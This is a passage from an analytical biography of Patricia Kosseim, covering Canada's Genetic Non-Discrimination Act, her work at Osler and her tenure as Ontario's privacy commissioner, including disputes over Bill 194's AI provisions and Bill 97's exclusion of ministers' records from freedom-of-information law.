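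The two sides also disagreed about how much premiums would rise if insurers lost access to test results. A study for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries predicted very large increases, while research commissioned by the OPC predicted a modest effect. The size of the effect depended largely on how many people would buy extra insurance after a bad result. Carman Baggaley, an OPC policy adviser, asked why people in Europe had not behaved as the actuaries expected after some 20 years of bans. Britain had a moratorium that let insurers ask about Huntington's disease and apply to add other conditions, but in 14 years they had not felt the need to apply. That is decent evidence against a collapse of the market, though Britain's rules covered only tests that predict future illness, while the Canadian bill also covered tests that diagnose an existing one.

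The 2014 bill failed. Law Times reported that Conservative senators gutted it in 2015, before an election changed the government. Senator James Cowan introduced a new version with the same number, and Kosseim and Therrien returned to the committee on 24 February 2016. By then the OPC had moved from asking for voluntary restraint to supporting a general ban. Therrien (2016), in *Appearance before the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights on Bill S-201*, asked for two changes:

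- The bill required written consent before anyone collected or used a person's results. The OPC wanted it to cover disclosing them too.
- Clauses 11 and 12 added genetic information to the definitions in the two federal privacy laws. The OPC wanted to delete them, because the existing definitions already covered it and naming one kind of information might lead people to read them more narrowly.

The Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights* (2016) records that the committee made both changes on 9 March. The minutes show that Kosseim answered questions at the February hearing. The second change is the sort of drafting point a lawyer would notice, but the minutes don't show who first thought of it. The full Senate passed the bill that April, with penalties of up to $1 million and five years in prison. The House of Commons passed it on 8 March 2017, according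 to openparliament.ca's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act*, and it became law that May. Of the matters described here, this is the one where Parliament most clearly did what the OPC had asked.

### Connected cars

On 28 March 2017 Kosseim accompanied Therrien to another Senate committee, which was studying internet-connected and self-driving cars. Therrien, who again gave the opening statement, said the cars could bring significant benefits, but consumers would trust them only if the flow of information was properly balanced with privacy, as Canadian Underwriter's *Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to fund project* (2017) reported. The OPC was about to fund an independent project to write a code of practice for the industry. Therrien sent the committee a further submission that November.

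In their January 2018 report, the senators recommended more powers for the privacy regulator, better cybersecurity, and radio spectrum reserved for the cars, according to The Wire Report's *Privacy, cybersecurity, spectrum key for connected cars* (2018). The OPC's lack of powers was an old problem. In 2014, when a senator asked Therrien whether he could force an insurer to cover someone it had wrongly refused, he said no. The Senate committee could only make recommendations. Kosseim left the OPC within weeks of the report.

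### Osler and AccessPrivacy

Kosseim joined Osler's privacy and data management group as counsel in March 2018. She had already worked with the firm as a client, when Jamal represented the commissioner in *Spencer*. At Osler, she worked mostly for organisations that had to comply with privacy law. She told McGill Law that she liked visiting them and meeting their boards, executives and privacy staff.

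She also led AccessPrivacy with Adam Kardash, the head of the firm's privacy practice. The subscription service gave clients basic privacy information and commentary on new developments online. Kosseim said it was meant to let clients find answers themselves at an affordable price. Osler also sold consulting services under the same name, so AccessPrivacy presumably brought in conventional legal and advisory work.

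Kosseim thought her years as a regulator were a large part of what she could offer. She said they had taught her how law and policy were developing, and how "the other side" was likely to see a situation and react. She had also seen what happened to organisations that got privacy wrong, which made it easier to give practical advice before problems arose. These advantages are plausible, although she had good reason to stress them when describing her own practice. She expected privacy lawyers to need more help from other disciplines, a view that fits her earlier work with researchers and ethicists.

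While at Osler she also taught at the University of Ottawa and kept her seat on The Ottawa Hospital's board, according to McGill Law.

McGill Law's profile is the only known published account that discusses her move from the regulator to a private firm in any detail, and it presents the move as an advantage for her clients. No known source looks critically at that move or at her return to regulation two years later. Both raised reasonable questions, because a firm that advises companies on dealing with regulators had hired a senior official from one, and she then left it to lead another. The overlap between the two jobs was smaller than it might seem, since the IPC mainly oversees public bodies and health care, while Osler's clients came from all sectors. Her seat on the hospital board was arguably closer to her IPC role than her work at Osler was.

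## Appointment and record as Ontario's commissioner

According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario, a cross-party panel unanimously recommended Kosseim as commissioner, the Assembly appointed her by order, and Speaker Ted Arnott announced the appointment on 14 April 2020. Arnott chaired the panel, whose other members were Paul Calandra of the governing Progressive Conservatives, Peggy Sattler of the New Democrats and Mike Schreiner of the Greens. Kosseim's term began on 1 July, after Brian Beamish retired. He had worked at the IPC for 21 years, the last six as commissioner.

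The handover took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Ontario Legislature Appoints Patricia Kosseim as Next Commissioner*, Beamish wrote that the office had closed its doors to the public and was striving to keep some of its tribunal services going. (The IPC acts as a tribunal when it rules on appeals from people whose requests for records an institution has refused.)

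On her first day, Kosseim said in *Message from the Commissioner Patricia Kosseim* that privacy and access issues were rising sharply where the public, private and health sectors met, and that she had worked in all three. Her most specific aims concerned recent additions to the IPC's mandate. The legislature had provided for fines under the health privacy law, though the IPC could not yet impose them. It had also given the office new duties concerning units that combine government data and privacy in child and family services. She promised to apply these rules in a "fair, practical and flexible" way.

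### The first term

After consulting institutions and the public, Kosseim chose four priorities for her five-year term: privacy and transparency in government, children and young people, digital health, and new police technology. The digital health priority continued her work at CIHR and included support for research using personal health information, as long as the research served the public good.

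Much of the work under these headings was guidance, which institutions could ignore. *From Vision to Impact* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025), the office's annual report for 2024, describes a privacy charter with twelve commitments for schools, advice on contracts with outside suppliers, and an update to the office's guidelines on removing identifying details from data. School boards could choose whether to sign the charter. Duball reported that at a 2025 symposium Kosseim was still urging them to sign, citing a recent breach at PowerSchool that had affected schools across Canada.

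Access to records improved most clearly at the environment ministry, which receives more requests than any other Ontario institution. Most come from businesses checking a property's history. The ministry relied on paper files, and in 2021 it answered fewer than 1.5% of requests within 30 days. By 2024 it answered 77% in that time. The ministry did most of this itself, by hiring staff, modernising its records and setting up a separate service for property searches. The IPC had drawn attention to the problem in an earlier annual report and commented on the ministry's progress.

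The IPC received nearly 1,000 more files in 2024 than in 2020, an increase of 30%, which implies a rise from roughly 3,300 to 4,300. It said that over the same five years it closed a record number of cases, cut the average time to resolve them and reduced its backlog by more than 17%. A new fast track for simple cases accounted for nearly 15% of closed files in its first nine months.

These are the office's own figures, and measuring from 2020 could exaggerate the growth in demand, because the pandemic may have kept people from filing requests and complaints that year. A temporary drop in filings would not explain the smaller backlog, which is better evidence that the office was working faster.

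The IPC could not use its power to impose administrative monetary penalties, which are fines issued without a prosecution, until the necessary regulation took effect in January 2024. It imposed its first in 2025, according to Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations*.

### Bill 194 and rules for AI in public bodies

Bill 194, which became law in November 2024, gave the IPC more power over privacy but no independent role in overseeing the government's use of AI. Its amendments to FIPPA required provincial institutions to report serious privacy breaches and assess privacy risks in advance, and gave the IPC wider powers to issue orders and share information with other Canadian regulators. Kosseim supported the aims of these amendments.

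The other part created a new statute on cyber security, AI and digital technology used by children. It let the government write most of the actual rules later, by regulation. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) sent the legislature a written submission while it was in recess, and Kosseim later spoke to the committee studying the bill. She wanted the statute itself to do three things:

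- require public bodies' AI systems to be safe, reliable, accountable and transparent, and to protect privacy and human rights;
- prohibit some uses of AI outright;
- give an independent body oversight, so that the government would not be supervising itself.

The government adopted none of these in the statute. Kosseim was pleased that some of her principles appeared in its Responsible Use of AI Directive, but a directive is much weaker protection because it is the government's instruction to its own institutions and can be changed without a vote. There is a reasonable case for leaving technical detail to regulations, since ministers can update them quickly as the technology changes. That case is weaker for prohibitions and oversight, which are meant to constrain the government.

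Her advice on children's data was also unsuccessful. She had asked the legislature to treat all of it as sensitive, and had warned that a minister's new power to regulate it overlapped with her own. She also wanted the same changes made to FIPPA's municipal companion act, so that a city and a provincial ministry would have the same duties after the same kind of breach. The government did not make the municipal changes in 2024, but it did in 2026, in Bill 97, which she opposed for other reasons. The law firm BLG (2026) described them as correcting an imbalance.

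### Renewal in 2025

Kosseim's first term was due to end in mid-2025. In her message in the 2024 annual report, which she sent to the Speaker on 12 June 2025, she thanked members of the Assembly for their confidence and referred to her "renewed mandate". No published order of reappointment is known, so this message is the best available confirmation from the Legislature's own collection. Global News' *Ford accuses FOI watchdog of ‘politicizing’ transparency clamp-down* (2026) dates her appointment by the legislature to 2025, which must refer to the renewal.

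The new term is probably five years, like the first, and would then end in mid-2030. Kosseim said in 2025 that she would prepare a plan for "the next five years", and her published plan covers 2026 to 2030, according to Lexpert. She was still in office when she presented the 2025 annual report, and there was no known report of her leaving by early December 2026.

### The premier's phone records

In November 2022 Premier Doug Ford's government decided to allow building on parts of the Greenbelt, a protected area of farmland and countryside around Toronto. The IPC handled several disputes over access to records of that decision. It found that people in government had used personal devices and email accounts for official business, used code words that made records hard to find, and documented key decisions poorly.

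One request, from Global News, was for a week of that month's call logs from Ford's personal phone. At the end of 2024 the IPC ruled in the broadcaster's favour. It ordered Ford to give civil servants the entries related to government business, and they would decide which to release. The government and Ford, through separate lawyers, asked a court to review the order, and the IPC suspended it while they did so.

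Three judges upheld the order in January 2026. Both the IPC and the court applied a test of "control", which depends on whether a record concerns government business and who ought to be in charge of it, not on who physically has it. Under this test, FIPPA still covers a premier's official calls when they are made on a personal phone.

The government said within days that it would appeal. On 13 March it also announced that it would change the law.

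### What Bill 97 changed

Bill 97 was a budget bill that also dealt with conservation authorities, ticket resale prices and a piece of land near Toronto's baseball stadium. It amended FIPPA to exclude the records of the premier, ministers, parliamentary assistants and their offices, retroactive to 1 January 1988.

FIPPA already had *exemptions* for cabinet secrets, personal information and confidential business information. An institution must justify using an exemption, and the requester can appeal to the IPC. Bill 97 instead created an *exclusion*, so the act does not apply at all to the records it covers. Kosseim told Global News (*Watchdog says transparency crackdown will make Ontario more secret and less secure*) that there would no longer be "even a conversation" about whether the public should see such records.

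According to WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained*, the exclusion does not cover records in the institution's own custody, a limit that some news coverage left out. Suppose a minister texts a developer about a zoning decision from a personal phone. Before Bill 97, a requester could argue that the ministry controlled the text. Now the text is out of reach if only the minister has it. If an aide forwarded it to a civil servant, though, the copy in the ministry's files is still subject to the act and its exemptions. The change therefore matters most for the records at issue in the Ford case, which exist only on a politician's own device.

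### The argument over the bill

Ford and his minister for public service delivery, Stephen Crawford, gave several reasons for the change. Kosseim answered some of them in interviews and a written submission. Her office answered others in a six-point list of "facts", reported in *Privacy commissioner challenges Doug Ford's reasons for changing access-to-information rules* (Welsh, 2026).

| The government's reason | The answer from Kosseim or her office |
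|---|---|
| The law was almost 40 years old | The government could modernise it with better technology and by publishing often-requested records, without excluding those of the most senior politicians |
| Ontario would match most provinces and the federal government | Ontario's law already matched those of eight other provinces, and the Supreme Court had read the federal law in a similar way |
| Releasing Ford's records would expose constituents' personal details | FIPPA already protected those details |
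| The province had to protect itself from China | Excluded records would be less secure, because FIPPA's privacy and security rules would no longer cover them |
| Ontario received 75,000 requests a year | Provincial institutions completed 27,344 in 2024 |
| Only the opposition and the media cared | The media made 4% of requests in 2024 |

Kosseim made a much stronger case than Crawford on how Ontario's law would compare with those of other jurisdictions. She wrote in her submission that dropping the control test would make Ontario's law "less transparent than even the federal law" (quoted in Global News, *Ontario FOI changes will make it 'less transparent'*, 2026). When Global News asked Crawford why Ontario was going further than other governments, he did not answer the question. He said instead that her word was "not gospel" and that she had lost a court case on cabinet confidentiality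 in 2024.

He was probably referring to the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling that Ford's letters setting out his ministers' tasks were confidential. The IPC did lose that case, but Beamish had ordered the letters' release in 2019, before Kosseim arrived, and the government had challenged the order in court.

The figures are less conclusive than either side suggested. Ford's 75,000 and the IPC's 27,344 may not be comparable, since the IPC's figure covers only requests that provincial institutions completed in 2024, while Ford was referring to 2025. His total may also include requests to municipalities. The IPC's 4% was a fair reply to his remark about the media, but it does not show who requests ministers' records. Many requests come from businesses asking about contaminated land, so journalists probably make up a much larger share of those seeking a premier's calls or a minister's emails.

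Kosseim's more original argument concerned security. The exclusion applied to FIPPA's privacy rules as well as its access rules, so the act would no longer require ministers' offices to protect these records with reasonable safeguards. She also asked what would happen to official messages on personal phones when their owners left government. Ministers might still protect their records voluntarily or under other rules, but removing FIPPA's duty to safeguard them seems unlikely to make them safer from foreign spies.

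She also warned that the right of access would be very difficult to restore once lost, even though the Liberals and New Democrats had promised to reverse the change. A later government could repeal the exclusion but could not recover messages that a former minister had already deleted.

### "Politically driven"

In a Canadian Press report, Kosseim said that the retroactive change sent the message that "if oversight bodies get in the way, just change the rules". On 24 March Ford said that he had never seen a privacy commissioner "go out and do media" and that he thought it was "very politically driven". Her office published its six points less than 24 hours later.

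They also disagreed about whether she had been consulted. Kosseim said the government announced the policy without consulting her, and that she could have suggested better options. Ford replied that the head of the civil service had had "a very good conversation" with her. His office then clarified that this official had spoken to her before the announcement and had been discussing "certain portions" of the changes with the IPC for a few months. Ford's office acknowledged that informing someone of a decision is different from consulting them. Both accounts could be true if the earlier discussions were about other parts of the bill, such as the new municipal privacy rules.

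Ford's charge has some basis, since Kosseim was campaigning publicly against a government bill, and her office had a stake in the result because the bill reduced its jurisdiction. But she objected to the bill's contents and did not endorse a party. She reports to the Assembly, not the premier, and commenting on access and privacy bills, as she had done with Bill 194, is an ordinary part of her job.

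Polls also suggest that opposition extended beyond Ford's political opponents. Abacus Data found 60% of people against the changes and 24% in favour, and 83% of Progressive Conservative voters expressed concern. A public-sector union commissioned that poll, but a separate one by Liaison Strategies found 65% against changing the law retroactively.

Ford admitted that the change was partly meant to kill the request for his phone records, according to a Canadian Press report republished by FIPA, a freedom-of-information group in British Columbia. His admission is the best evidence of the government's motives. It doesn't rule out the other reasons, but it explains why the change had to be retroactive. If the government had only wanted to modernise the law, it could have applied the new rules to future records.

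### Passage and aftermath

The government skipped the committee stage, where the public and the IPC could have given evidence and members could have proposed amendments. The bill passed on 23 April by 57 votes to 33 while opposition members chanted "FOI" (Burns, 2026, *Ontario FOI changes ‘one of the most serious attacks’*). It received royal assent the next day (Ontario Gazette, 2026, *Volume 159 Issue 19*). Schreiner, who had helped select Kosseim six years earlier, criticised the government for burying the changes in a budget bill. Kosseim's office said it was "disappointed" and had lost the chance to take part in the democratic process.

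Civil servants were not ready for the new law. The government stopped work on all freedom-of-information requests for more than a week while senior officials worked out how to apply the rules. Global News' *Inside the Ford government’s pause on all freedom of information requests* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

The government lost in court again on 19 May, when the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to hear its appeal over Ford's phone, according to Global News (2026). An IPC adjudicator reinstated the 2024 order and gave civil servants 30 days to obtain the call records and decide what to release. The IPC's victory had little practical effect, because officials could now make a new decision under the new law, and they refused access, as Global News' *Ontario applies new transparency law to Premier Doug Ford’s cellphone, denies access* (2026) reported.

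The IPC had already said that a requester could appeal such a refusal, but the appeal would probably be narrow. Global News could argue that the exclusion does not cover the call logs. If the exclusion does cover them, the IPC can no longer consider whether the public interest favours their release.

By September the IPC was reporting that institutions disobeyed its orders more often than in the past, according to Woodward (2026), in *Ontario transparency watchdog warns government is dodging its orders*. It had ordered the labour ministry to respond by 21 August to nine requests from CTV News about the Skills Development Fund, but more than a month later the ministry had not replied. The province's auditor general had found that the fund, a training programme, was not fair, transparent or accountable. The Trillium, a political news site, had paid $4,000 in fees and deposits for its own requests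 about the fund and won an order in July, which the ministry also ignored. The government said it would continue to comply with FIPPA.

The IPC can go to court to enforce its orders on health information and child services, but not those on freedom of information. British Columbia's commissioner can enforce both kinds. Wilfully disobeying an IPC order is an offence. The office said this gave institutions a strong incentive to comply, but the labour ministry's silence suggests it is not always strong enough.
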